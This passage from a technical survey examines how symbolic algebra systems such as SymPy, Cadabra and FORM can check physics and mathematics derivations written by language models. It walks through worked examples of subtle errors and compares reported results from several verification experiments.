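The model's version had $\sigma^3$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The checking agent built by Gao and colleagues found this by having SymPy redo the integral, but differentiation is enough to check the formula. Raising the lower limit $\nu$ removes a thin strip from the integral, so the integral's derivative with respect to $\nu$ is $-\nu^2P(\nu)$. The right-hand side has the same derivative, so the two sides can differ only by a constant. Both go to zero as $\nu$ goes to infinity, so the constant is zero and the formula holds for every $\nu$.

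The same test leaves a remainder of $(1-\sigma)\,\nu^2P(\nu)$ for the model's version. This remainder is zero at $\sigma=1$, so the wrong formula would pass a numerical check that sets the variance to 1 for convenience.

### Steps that need a condition

Limits, asymptotic expansions, dropped boundary terms and exchanges of sums and integrals all work under some conditions and fail under others. To find the total power radiated by a hot body, one needs the integral of $x^3/(e^x-1)$ from 0 to infinity. The usual method expands the fraction and integrates each term:

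$$\int_0^\infty\frac{x^3}{e^x-1}\,dx=\sum_{n=1}^\infty\int_0^\infty x^3e^{-nx}\,dx=\sum_{n=1}^\infty\frac{6}{n^4}=\frac{\pi^4}{15}.$$

A computer algebra system can certify the individual integrals and the final sum. Exchanging the sum and the integral requires a theorem, such as the one that allows the exchange when all the terms are non-negative, which is easy to confirm here.

The same method fails for

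$$f(g)=\int_0^\infty\frac{e^{-x}}{1+gx}\,dx.$$

Expanding the fraction in powers of $gx$ and integrating gives $1-g+2g^2-6g^3+\dots$, whose $n$-th term has size $n!\,g^n$. At $g=0.1$ the terms shrink at first, but the $n=30$ term is about 265, and the series diverges. The expansion of the fraction is valid only for $gx<1$, while the integral runs over all positive $x$.

The series is still useful if one stops early. For any $N$,

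$$\frac{1}{1+gx}=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(-gx)^n+\frac{(-gx)^N}{1+gx},$$

which is ordinary algebra. Integrating the last term shows that the first $N$ terms miss $f(g)$ by at most $N!\,g^N$. At $g=0.1$, ten terms give 0.9155, the true value is 0.9156, and the bound is 0.0004. So a checker should reject "$f$ equals the series" and can certify "$f$ equals the first ten terms to within 0.0004". Many expansions in the strength of an interaction behave like this one, and physicists usually write them without an error bound.

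Boundary terms need the same attention. One way to solve the damped oscillator is to multiply its equation by $e^{-pt}$, with positive $p$, and integrate over all later times. Integration by parts turns the equation into

$$(p^2+\gamma p+\omega_0^2)\,X(p)=(p+\gamma)\,x_0+v_0,$$

where $X(p)$ is the integral of $x(t)e^{-pt}$ and $x_0$ and $v_0$ are the initial position and velocity. The boundary terms at infinity vanish because the motion dies out. Those at $t=0$ are the whole right-hand side, and a derivation that drops them too concludes that the mass never moves.

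### Steps outside algebra

The lowest note of a pipe open at both ends has frequency $c/2L$, where $c$ is the speed of sound and $L$ is the pipe's length. For a 50 cm pipe in air, that is 343 Hz. If one end is closed, the frequency is $c/4L$, or about 172 Hz. SymPy can confirm that each solution satisfies the same wave equation and its own boundary conditions, but it can't confirm which boundary conditions apply, because that depends on whether the actual pipe has a closed end.

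A computer algebra system cannot certify the choice of physical model. Lu and colleagues describe a simulation of spins in contact with a bath of other spins. They warn that a language model may put both sets of spins on the same lattice sites unless the prompt forbids it. The resulting energy formula is valid input for any algebra system, but it describes the wrong physical system.

Symmetry arguments combine a claim that a program can test with one that it can't. If a potential satisfies $V(-x)=V(x)$ and a bound particle is in a state of definite energy, its average position is zero. A program can test $V(-x)=V(x)$, but it can't determine the particle's state from the potential. For a harmonic oscillator in an equal superposition of its two lowest energy states, the average position varies sinusoidally with amplitude $\sqrt{\hbar/2m\omega}$, even though the potential is symmetric.

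Whether a term is negligible can be tested once someone supplies numbers and a tolerance. Suppose two quantum states have energies that differ by $\Delta$ and are coupled by $v$. Perturbation theory, an expansion in powers of $v$, gives a drop of $v^2/\Delta$ in the lower energy to leading order, while the exact drop is $\frac12(\sqrt{\Delta^2+4v^2}-\Delta)$. The approximation is 1% too large for $v=0.1\Delta$ and 62% too large for $v=\Delta$. The algebra is the same in both cases, and the author has to decide how much error is acceptable for the application.

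An experiment with GPT-4 produced several derivations whose algebra was coherent but whose physics was wrong. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, expanded derivations from Wikipedia into 218 short ones, with about one operation per step. They gave the model the premises and the final equation and asked for the steps between. Then they removed one or two premises from the prompt, so that the model had to supply them or find another route. They graded 300 derivations by hand:

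| Premises removed | Derivations judged mathematically coherent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 57% |

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The graders were also lenient about physics, so a derivation could count as coherent even if it made no physical sense.

In one derivation of Gauss's law, the model cancelled the integrals on both sides of an equation. This is valid only if the electric field and the charge density are the same everywhere. SymPy would accept the step if the checking code entered both as plain symbols, for the same reason it accepted energy conservation for the damped oscillator in the previous section. Another derivation was consistent only if position and momentum commute in quantum mechanics, which they don't. In a third, on refraction, the model assumed that light crosses the boundary between two materials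 at 1 m/s without bending.

Many derivations worked backwards from the goal. One had to show that $\sigma_p^2$, the spread in a particle's momentum, equals $\langle g|g\rangle$, the product of a quantum state with itself. GPT-4 defined $\langle g|$ as the integral for $\sigma_p^2$ and $|g\rangle$ as 1. Their product is then $\sigma_p^2$, and an algebra system that treats the two as ordinary numbers will confirm the equality. But $\langle g|$ and $|g\rangle$ are two forms of the same vector, so choosing one determines the other.

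Meadows and colleagues conclude that adding a symbolic solver doesn't by itself fix such errors, because the physical assumptions determine which steps are allowed. Wrongly treating operators as commuting is a partial exception, since the checking code would expose this error if it declared the operators noncommuting.

In a later experiment, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas removed the results of derivatives and integrals from the prompts, and step skipping rose by up to 300% (*Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*). When a model skips steps, a line-by-line checker has fewer claims to test, and each claim covers more of the derivation.

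### The limits of a SymPy verifier

Gao and colleagues summarise what their agent could verify in theoretical physics problems, from graduate to research level:

| Mathematical operation | Verifiable? |
|---|---|
| Polynomial and rational function algebra | Yes |
| Standard differentiation and integration | Yes |
| Residue calculation at poles | Yes |
| Approximations and taking limits | Partially |
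| General tensor manipulations (general relativity) | No |
| Advanced path integrals (quantum field theory) | No |

This is their own assessment, and they don't give success rates for each row. They attribute the last two entries to SymPy's lack of direct, general-purpose tools for such work. When the agent couldn't verify an advanced step, it sometimes marked down a correct solution, turning an inconclusive verdict into a false rejection.

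A "yes" for an operation also doesn't extend to the way a derivation uses the result. One of their problems asks how many particles an expanding universe produces. The answer involves an integral of the form

$$\int\frac{\omega'(\eta)}{2\omega(\eta)}\,e^{-2i\int\omega\,d\eta}\,d\eta,\qquad \omega^2=k^2+m^2a^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a time coordinate, $k$ the wavenumber, $m$ the particle's mass and $a(\eta)$ the size of the universe relative to some reference. The main contribution comes from a complex value of $\eta$ at which $\omega=0$. If $\delta$ is the distance from that point, $\omega$ is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so $\omega'/2\omega$ is $1/4\delta$ and its residue is 1/4.

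The agent correctly confirmed that the residue is $1/4$. The solution then multiplied it by $2\pi$ to get a prefactor of $\pi/2$. This step is valid only if the rest of the integrand returns to its starting value after a circuit around the point, but the exponent contains $\delta^{3/2}$, which changes sign. Substituting $u=\delta^{3/2}$ removes the root and turns $d\delta/(4\delta)$ into $du/(6u)$, so the prefactor is $\pi/3$.

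The location of the point was also wrong. The solution calculated it from a formula for $a(\eta)$ that applies only at negative $\eta$, but the point has a positive real part. The agent confirmed that step too, because the point does satisfy the solution's equation.

The agent still gave the solution a score of 0, because a later integral lacked a factor of $a_e$, the value of $a$ at the end of the early rapid expansion. If the solution had included that factor, the answer would still have been wrong, but none of the recorded checks would have flagged an error. Gao and colleagues call the verification less convincing here than in the halo problem.

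### Tensors, diagrams and path integrals

Other software can do much of the tensor algebra that this verifier couldn't. In relativity, $F_{\mu\nu}$ denotes the electromagnetic field, and exchanging its indices reverses its sign. Suppose a derivation claims that $A^\mu A^\nu F_{\mu\nu}=0$, with a sum over both indices. Since the names of summed indices don't matter, one can swap $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$A^\mu A^\nu F_{\mu\nu}=A^\nu A^\mu F_{\nu\mu}=-A^\mu A^\nu F_{\mu\nu}.$$

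The expression equals its own negative, so it is zero. Cadabra, a free system for field theory, and xAct, a set of Mathematica packages, automate this reasoning by putting every term into canonical form.

Some identities relate three or more terms, so renaming indices in a single term isn't enough. For the Riemann tensor, which describes the curvature of spacetime, the identity $R_{abcd}+R_{acdb}+R_{adbc}=0$ implies

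$$R_{abcd}R^{acbd}=\tfrac12R_{abcd}R^{abcd}.$$

According to *A field-theory motivated approach to symbolic computer algebra*, Cadabra was the first system to handle such multi-term symmetries in general. It also accepts formulas in TeX, the typesetting language physicists already use, which removes much of the translation described in the previous section. Its second version added calculations with explicit components and a link to SymPy (*New Features in the Second Version of the Cadabra Computer Algebra System*, 2019).

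Physicists use FORM and FeynCalc to calculate Feynman diagrams. *Using Two Types of Computer Algebra Systems to Solve Maxwell Optics Problems* (2016) describes FORM as a batch-processing system that can handle very large expressions and that other systems often call in the background. Feynman diagram calculations involve gamma matrices, which satisfy $\gamma^\mu\gamma^\nu\gamma_\mu=(2-d)\gamma^\nu$ in $d$ dimensions. Loop calculations often keep $d$ as a symbol to control infinities, so a checker that sets $d=4$ too early can lose finite terms.

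Language-model agents already use these programs. In *FeynFacet* (2026), agents compare the spin and colour algebra from FeynCalc, FORM and Tracer, and use physical checks to find the source of disagreements. *SolutionsX* (2026) gives agents an xAct-based package that computes and verifies solutions of supergravity, a family of theories that extend general relativity.

Mirkov (2026), in *fieldsmith*, writes every tensor as explicit components instead of using abstract indices. His library, about 2,700 lines of Python built on SymPy, reads a Lagrangian (the function from which one derives a theory's field equations) in LaTeX. The electromagnetic potential becomes four unknown functions of $t$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The left side of $\partial_\nu\partial_\mu F^{\mu\nu}=0$ then has 16 terms. Four are zero, and the other twelve cancel in pairs because the order of partial derivatives doesn't matter.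 Because the functions are arbitrary, this proves the identity for every electromagnetic field, but only for the chosen metric and number of dimensions.

Writing out components makes the expressions longer. The Lagrangian for SU(2), the symmetry group behind the weak force, expands to 180 terms, and the library verifies its gauge invariance in about six seconds. For SU(3), the group of the strong force, the Lagrangian has 1,650 terms, and Mirkov calls SU(4) and larger groups impractical. The library covers only classical fields that commute and treats the metric as fixed, so it fills part of the tensor gap in Gao and colleagues' table but not the gap for quantum field theory.

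Mirkov also reports mistakes in his own checks. Two early examples tested whether a tensor was symmetric by permuting labels in a way that changed nothing, so any tensor would have passed. Another routine writes a result as a combination of proposed terms, for example to confirm that a field equation is $\partial_\mu F^{\mu\nu}=0$. At first it accepted results with extra terms, because SymPy's `solve` silently ignored equations that didn't contain the unknown coefficients. He now also runs his checks on cases that must fail, such as a mass term with the wrong sign.

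Computer algebra can certify some parts of a path integral, which adds up contributions from every path a particle can take between two points. Physicists define it by cutting the travel time into $N$ slices, integrating over the position at each cut and letting $N$ grow. For a free particle, each integral is Gaussian and combines two time slices into one of the same form, whose duration is the sum of theirs. SymPy can check this step, and the result is the same for every $N$, so taking the limit doesn't change it. For most potentials the integrals have no closed form, and a quantum field adds an integration variable at every point in space.

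### Operators that don't commute

Declaring operators non-commutative in SymPy preserves their order but doesn't supply the rules for reordering them. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, adds these rules to compare a model's answer with a reference answer.

The problem's author declares whether the answer contains non-commuting expressions. This information goes only to the grading program, so it gives the model no hint. The program replaces the operators with non-commutative SymPy symbols, applies the exchange rules until both answers are in normal order, and tests whether they are equal.

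In the usual normal order, the operators with a dagger, which create particles, stand to the left of those that remove particles. Electrons are fermions, for which $cc^\dagger=1-c^\dagger c$ and $c^2=0$. The square of the operator that counts electrons in a state is therefore

$$(c^\dagger c)^2=c^\dagger(cc^\dagger)c=c^\dagger c-c^\dagger c^\dagger cc=c^\dagger c.$$

For fermions, $(a^\dagger a)^2=a^\dagger a$, because the count $a^\dagger a$ can only be 0 or 1. For bosons, such as photons, the rule is $aa^\dagger=1+a^\dagger a$, so $(a^\dagger a)^2=a^\dagger a^\dagger aa+a^\dagger a$. The checker must therefore use the rules for the kind of particle the symbol describes. If it applied the fermion rules to photons, it would accept $n^2=n$ for the number of photons $n$, which is false for two or more.

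With several fermion states, the creation operators also need a fixed order among themselves, because $c_1^\dagger c_2^\dagger=-c_2^\dagger c_1^\dagger$. Normal ordering is a convention, and *Local Integrals of Motion in Quasiperiodic Many-Body Localized Systems* (2021) explains that it depends on a reference state. Moving the creation operators to the left corresponds to choosing the vacuum, but physicists also use other reference states, such as the ground state of a non-interacting system.

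Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer can't show that a result is correct if the reference is wrong. When experts reviewed the benchmark for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they found errors in 30 of its 50 questions. They repaired 29 and excluded one.

### Checks based on physics

A checker can find errors in the premises only by comparing the derivation with something outside it. Physicists routinely check dimensions, known limits, conservation laws and gauge independence, and compare formulas with numerical solutions. The table applies these checks to the two mistakes from the damped oscillator example: the stray factor of 2 in the equation of motion and the missing division of $\gamma^2$ by 4. The numerical row uses the earlier values, $m=1$ kg, $k=1$ N/m and $b=0.2$ kg/s, with the mass released from rest at 1 m.

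| Check | $2\gamma$ in the equation of motion | Missing division by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Passes | Passes |
| No friction ($b\to0$) | Passes | Passes |
| No spring ($k\to0$) | Fails: velocity decays at the rate $2b/m$ instead of $b/m$ | Fails: displacement can grow without limit |
| Very strong friction | Fails: slow return at the rate $k/2b$ instead of $k/b$ | Fails: displacement can grow without limit |
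| Energy loss equals $bv^2$ | Fails: loss is $2bv^2$ | Fails: an extra term $\frac34m\gamma^2xv$ remains |
| Gauge independence | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Numerical solution at 10 s ($-0.337$ m) | Fails: formula gives $-0.136$ m | Fails: formula gives $-0.356$ m |

A dimensional check finds missing powers, such as $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma^2$, but not missing numerical factors. Physicists often set $\hbar=c=1$, which weakens the check further because it hides a lost factor of $c$. A program can do a similar test without units by rescaling variables. In the halo problem, $X$ has no units, but doubling $X$, $\nu$ and $\sigma$ together must multiply the integral of $X^2$ by four, whereas the model's formula grows by a factor of eight.

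**Known limits.** The choice of limit matters because both mistakes involve friction, so the frictionless limit can't reveal them. The other two limits keep the friction and remove something else. When friction is very strong, the acceleration is negligible, which leaves $b\dot x=-kx$ and a decay rate of $k/b$. This rate takes one line to derive and doesn't use $\gamma$, so confusion about how $\gamma$ is defined can't affect it.

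**Conservation laws.** The energy $E$ of the oscillator satisfies

$$\frac{dE}{dt}+bv^2=v\,(m\ddot x+b\dot x+kx)$$

for any function $x(t)$, whether or not it solves the equation of motion. SymPy can therefore confirm the identity without solving anything. The bracket is zero for a correct solution, and then the energy falls at exactly the rate $bv^2$. The checker has to take the friction force from the problem, though. If it reads the force off the model's equation with $2\gamma$, it expects a loss of $2bv^2$ and the mistake passes.

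Fieldsmith tests conservation laws for fields in the same way. A conserved current usually has zero divergence only for solutions of the field equations, so the library adds a term that makes the identity true for all fields. It also reports any terms left over when a proposed symmetry fails. For example, testing scale invariance for a field of mass $m$ leaves a term proportional to $m^2\phi^2$, which shows that the mass breaks the symmetry.

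**Gauge independence.** In electromagnetism, adding the derivatives of any function $\alpha$ to the potential $A_\mu$ leaves the electric and magnetic fields unchanged, so no measurable result may depend on $\alpha$. If a calculation involves several Feynman diagrams, this dependence often cancels only in their sum, so checking for it can detect a missing diagram or a wrong relative sign. In fieldsmith's tests, the check detected a wrong sign convention for the gauge field. It would not detect an extra overall factor of 2, because twice a gauge-independent result is still gauge-independent. The damped oscillator has no gauge freedom. The nearest equivalent is the choice of origin for $x$, and neither mistake affects it.

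To check the formula with a **numerical solution**, the program solves $m\ddot x=-kx-b\dot x$ in small time steps and compares the results. The numerical solution doesn't rely on any part of the derivation, including $\gamma$. With the division by 4 missing, the two results differ by only about 2 cm after ten seconds. A rough comparison by eye might miss this, but an ordinary solver's error is far smaller.

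When someone has a formula for the solution, it can be easier to substitute it into the original equations and evaluate the remainder, which is zero for an exact solution. Mirkov does this for a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, because the expressions are too complicated to simplify reliably. At random points, the remainder was at most about $10^{-164}$ for the correct sign of the gauge field and 0.45 for the opposite sign.

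## Experiments with a separate checker of the model's steps

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Lample and Charton checked a neural network's integrals by differentiating them and its solutions of differential equations by substituting them back into the equations, using SymPy to compare expressions. Their network gave only final answers. More recent experiments check the steps of a written derivation and measure how many more problems a language model gets right with this checking.

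### Choosing among fifty solutions

Gao and colleagues tested their checking agent on TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. They used the harder problems, 11 at Level 3, 14 at Level 4 and 11 at Level 5. A model generated 50 candidate solutions to each problem, and the agent helped pick one.

Each solution ends in a formula, which the model also writes as a Python function. A program runs these functions on five test inputs and keeps one solution from each group with the same outputs. The agent then checks each remaining solution ten times in the way the first section described, scores it 0 or 1 each time, and averages the scores. If several solutions tie for the top score, the model compares them in pairs, and the one that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer.

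The agent found an average of 8.2 steps per solution and wrote scripts for 83% of them, so scoring a solution ten times takes about 68 scripts. Ties occurred in 31% of problems, and Gao and colleagues found that the pairwise comparisons did little better than chance.

They compared the method with a majority vote, which picks the most common answer among the 50 solutions, and with a "simple verifier", which asks the same model ten times whether the whole solution is correct. They also counted the problems for which at least one of the 50 solutions was correct, since no selection method can do better. The table gives the number of problems solved. They took 20 of the harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

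| Model and problems | One attempt, on average | Simple verifier | Majority vote | SymPy verifier | At least one of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Level 4 (14) | 8.9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Level 5 (11) | 3.2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Level 3 (11) | 5.8 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Level 4 (14) | 1.8 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Level 5 (11) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
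| o4-mini-high, Level 4 (14) | 7.4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| o4-mini-high, Level 5 (11) | 2.3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0, AIME (20) | 2.3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5, AIME (20) | 14.3 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

The most prominent result is for Gemini 2.5 Pro at Level 5, where the SymPy verifier reaches 54.5% and majority vote 36.4%. That is six correct answers against four on 11 problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The verifier's largest lead is three problems, for Gemini 2.0 Flash at Level 4. Majority vote does better for Gemini 2.5 Pro at Level 4, and the two methods tie in three other rows. Over the seven TPBench rows, the verifier gets 48 correct answers and majority vote 42, but the rows reuse the same 36 problems, so they aren't independent evidence.

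Symbolic checking seems to have a real but modest advantage over majority vote, which needs no checking. Gao and colleagues suggest that symbolic checks matter more for theoretical physics than for AIME problems because the physics calculations are more complicated. The numbers fit that explanation but are too small to establish it.

### Rereading or recomputing

The agent rereads every step and also recomputes most of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to both, but none of their comparisons separates their effects. The simple verifier judges the solution as a whole and runs no code. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solves 3 of the 36 TPBench problems, while the SymPy verifier solves 18.

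The simple verifier is a weak baseline, however. Picking one of Flash's 50 attempts at random would solve 7.8 problems on average. Removing duplicates probably contributes to the simple verifier's poor result, because a correct answer that appeared 20 times then counts no more than a wrong one that appeared once. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at Level 4, the simple verifier and the SymPy verifier both solve ten problems. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same instructions without SymPy.

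### The halo problem, step by step

The dark-matter halo problem from the first section shows what the agent can catch. The problem gives the number density of halos as

$$n=\bar n\,\max(0,\,1+bX),$$

where $X$ is the fluctuation in the matter density, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $b$ is the bias, which sets how strongly halos respond to it. The maximum prevents negative densities. The task is to find the effective bias $b_{\text{eff}}$, the relative change in the mean halo density when $X$ rises slightly everywhere.

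Such a rise affects the density only where $X$ is above the cutoff $\nu=-1/b$. Write $p$ for the probability of this and $I_1$ for the integral of $XP(X)$ above the cutoff. Then

$$b_{\text{eff}}=\frac{b\,p}{p+b\,I_1}.$$

The numerator in the solution came from $I_1$ and $I_2$, the corresponding integral of $X^2P(X)$. Both integrals had an extra factor of $\sigma$, which turned the numerator into $b\sigma p$ and also changed the denominator. For $b=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the effective bias should be 1.55, but these errors give 0.87.

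The agent made eight checks. It rejected the two wrong integrals and passed two steps that don't depend on them. It also passed the other four steps, but the scripts for those checks started from the solution's flawed expressions. Checking a known limit would have exposed the mistake without recomputing an integral. When $\sigma$ is very small, the density almost never reaches zero, so the effective bias must approach $b$, but the solution's formula approaches zero.

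One of the passes looks like a false acceptance. With $y=1/(\sqrt2\,b\sigma)$, the last simplification should produce $1+\operatorname{erf}(y)$, but the printed solution has $1+\operatorname{erfc}(y)$. The agent's script contains `erf`, so it tested the correct expression instead of the written one, which is the silent repair described in the section on translation. Unless the error is only a misprint in the published text, the agent missed it in a solution with correct integrals.

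The agent's evidence in the particle-production problem is weaker. The agent rejected a phase integral for missing a factor of $1/a_e$, but its script doesn't integrate anything, as Gao and colleagues note. The script takes the imaginary part of a formula that the agent typed in. For $k=5$, $m=1.5$, $a_e=2$ and $H_I=1$, where $H_I$ is the early expansion rate, that imaginary part and the solution's formula both give −4, but the recorded output corresponds to −2. Running the script as printed would therefore have confirmed the step that the agent rejected, although the solution deserved its score of 0 for other reasons.

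### Checking equations while the model writes

Elimelech and colleagues' checker doesn't use a language model. Their program extracts finished equations from the text and tests them numerically, as described in the first section. It ignores definitions, equations with different symbols on the two sides, trivially short claims, and claims it has already judged. When an equation fails, the program inserts a sentence that sounds as if the model had noticed the error itself. The sentence gives the differing values of the two sides but no correction. The program interrupts at most three times per problem, and never because of an inconclusive check.

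Three open-weight models answered 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Each model answered every problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the checker | 62.4% | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| Correct with the checker | 68.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
| Problems correct all five times, without → with | 796 → 958 | 428 → 451 | 254 → 255 |
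| Answers interrupted at least once | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Gain among flagged answers, in percentage points | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Tokens per answer, without → with | 3,320 → 3,520 | 2,579 → 2,748 | 1,753 → 1,877 |

These results are much stronger statistical evidence than the TPBench results because each model gave 13,500 answers in each condition. The gain for Qwen3-30B is far larger than the reported uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.5 points, but the gain for Qwen3-4B is not much larger than its uncertainties of 0.5 and 1.0 points.

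To see where the gain came from, the researchers later ran the same detection rule on the answers written without the checker. This let them compare answers written with and without the checker separately for flagged and unflagged answers. Unflagged answers showed no clear change. For Qwen3-30B, flagged answers made up 53% of the total and improved by 10.2 points, which accounts for 5.4 points of the overall 5.6-point improvement.

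The experiment has no condition in which the program interrupts the model at random lines, so part of the gain could come from the interruption alone. A prompt to look again might help even at a line with no error. Gao and colleagues' experiment has the same ambiguity between rereading and recomputing, though in this one the program also gives the model the line that failed and the size of the discrepancy.

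The gain was largest on problems that the model sometimes solved unaided. Elimelech and colleagues grouped the problems by the number of correct answers in four unchecked attempts and measured the gain on a fifth attempt. For Qwen3-30B, problems with one to three correct answers accounted for about 82% of the net gain. This makes sense, because the inserted sentence can point out a slip but can't supply a method the model doesn't know.

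Depending on the model, the checker found a failed equation in only 22% to 72% of wrong answers. Of those, 21% to 51% became correct when the checker intervened. The benchmark also suits this design because its problems consist of explicit symbolic calculations. A physics derivation with more prose, approximations and definitions would give the checker fewer equations to test.

The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply that at least about half of the program's flags fell on answers that turned out right without any intervention. The program flagged at least 53% of the answers Qwen3-30B wrote without help. Of those answers, 37.6% were wrong, and the program caught at most 72% of the wrong ones, so flagged wrong answers made up at most 27% of all answers.

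Some of these flags probably marked real errors that the model later corrected. Others may have been false alarms, because the program ignores the problem's assumptions, such as that a volume is positive. Accuracy among flagged answers rose by 10.2 points, so the correct flags evidently helped more than the false ones hurt.

The checker adds only 6–7% more tokens, mostly because the model reworks the failed step. On average, the program discards only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer, because it detects a failure soon after the model writes it. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' method needs 50 solutions and up to several thousand scripts for one problem.

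### Comparisons with and without tools

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to separating rereading from recomputing. In its system, MATH-VF, a language model first rewrites a solution in a simple logical language and records which earlier statements each conclusion needs. A second model, the critic, judges each conclusion using only those statements, which rarely number more than four. The critic can call SymPy or Z3, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once.

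Experiments compared MATH-VF with a critic that reads the original solution step by step without tools. DeepSeek-V3 was the critic in both cases. In one test, the critics chose among eight solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Critic without tools | MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 83.1% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
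| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.1% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.7% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

MATH-VF scores 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points higher than the critic without tools, or roughly one to ten problems in 500. It scores lower than majority vote on the solutions by Qwen2.5-72B. MATH-VF adds the logical rewriting and the tools together, so even these small gains may not be due to SymPy.

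Zhou and Zhang report a bigger difference when the critics judge single solutions. MATH-VF scores between 92.4% and 95.7%, and the critic without tools between 87.9% and 90.6%. They describe these scores as accuracy in deciding whether a solution contains errors, but their result for the proof assistant Coq suggests otherwise. About a fifth of DeepSeek-V2.5's solutions were wrong, and Coq accepted hardly any of its solutions. Coq should have scored about 20% just for rejecting the wrong ones, but it scored 3.9%. The scores may instead be the share of correct solutions that each method accepts. If so, a critic that approved everything would score 100%, because the scores would not count false acceptances.

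Both systems can also send their criticism back to the model for a new attempt. DeepSeek-V3 reached 90.1% when it reviewed its own solutions without tools and 92.4% with MATH-VF's feedback. The other three models improved by similar amounts, but their feedback came from DeepSeek-V3, so part of their gain may come from a different model's help. On another benchmark, ProcessBench, a model trained to score solution steps did better than MATH-VF on three of four problem sets without using an algebra system.

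The worked example in Zhou and Zhang's appendix shows how a critic with tools can still accept a false claim. It starts from

$$f(x)=3^xx^2-3^xy-3^x+x^2-y-1$$

and asks whether $f(x)<0$ implies $x^2<y$. The critic writes the factorisation as $(3^x+1)(x^2-y+1)$, and the printed tool result agrees. The correct second factor is $x^2-y-1$. At $x=0$ and $y=-\frac12$, $f$ is −1, but $x^2$ is not less than $y$, so the claim is false. The critic's verdict is "True". This may be a misprint, since SymPy would not return that factorisation. But the critic doesn't call SymPy directly. It passes its request to another language model that operates the tool, and a mistake can enter there as well.

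Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AMTFV*, check final answers instead of steps, but their comparison is better controlled because all the methods start from the same first answer. In their system, one agent describes the computation needed and another writes the code for it. Suppose a chocolate bar costs $c$ and a vanilla bar $c+2$, and someone buys six chocolate and three vanilla bars. To check the answer $8c+6$ for the total cost, the first agent requests the simplified difference between the total and the answer. SymPy returns $c$ instead of zero, so the answer fails.

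One comparison nearly isolates the effect of running code. In ProgCo, an earlier method, a model writes a program to check its answer. A variant, ProgCo-Py, also runs Python and returns the output. The researchers tested both on 170 competition problems with seven model configurations.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| ProgCo-Py | 12.2% | 4.2% |
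| AMTFV | 18.4% | 2.8% |

Running Python corrected somewhat more wrong answers and made slightly more correct ones wrong. AMTFV did better on both measures, but it also adds the separate request, the SymPy toolbox and a way to revise an inadequate check, so its lead can't be credited to SymPy alone. *SymCode* (2025) isolated SymPy's effect by replacing it with numerical libraries, which lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 48.3%, but there the model used SymPy to solve the problems rather than to check solutions.

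Changing correct answers to wrong ones matters most when the model is already good. DeepSeek-Flash in thinking mode solved 151 of the 170 problems at the first attempt. Simple reflection without tools reduced this to 143 and ProgCo-Py reduced it to 150, while AMTFV raised it to 152.

### Independence and context

Elimelech and colleagues' program is independent of the model but checks each equation in isolation. Gao and colleagues' agent has access to the whole solution, but it may make the same mistakes as the model. Other systems are designed to combine independence from the model with more context than a single equation.

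A fixed program can check more if the model writes its steps in a fixed format. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), each step names an operation, its inputs and its results with units. The program repeats the operation and accepts the step if the numbers agree to within one part in 100,000 and the units match. Unlike Elimelech and colleagues' program, it can reject a wrong unit. It does not check whether the model chose the right operation, so a step with the wrong operation passes if the model carried it out correctly.

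Yin found that a fixed checker doesn't help much if a language model selects its input. His agent splits a problem into parts, solves them, checks them with a SymPy program and combines the results. The program passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 mathematics problems, the agent solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same kind of model without these added steps solved all 20 each time. Yin attributes this mainly to the way the model split the problems. Sometimes the checker received the wrong subproblem, and sometimes the final answer was never passed to it. The checker caught some errors, including a discriminant of $16m+12$ that should have been $8m-4$. The test is small, and the plain model's perfect scores left no room for improvement, so it mainly shows that the added steps can do harm.

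*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for string theory calculations, reviews both individual results and the derivation as a whole. The solver records each result together with the earlier entries it relies on. A separate language model receives only the new entry and those earlier ones, and recomputes quantities with its own tools. When the solver proposes a final answer, another reviewer works backwards from it to the problem statement, and the system withholds the answer until this reviewer approves it.

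For the damped oscillator with the stray factor of 2, the narrow review would make the mistake easy to find by showing the equation of motion next to the force law and the definition of $\gamma$, provided the solver lists both of these as sources. If the solver lists only the equation of motion when it derives the roots, a reviewer of that step sees correct algebra, and the mistake has to be found in the review of the whole solution.

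## Experiments in which the model calls the algebra system itself

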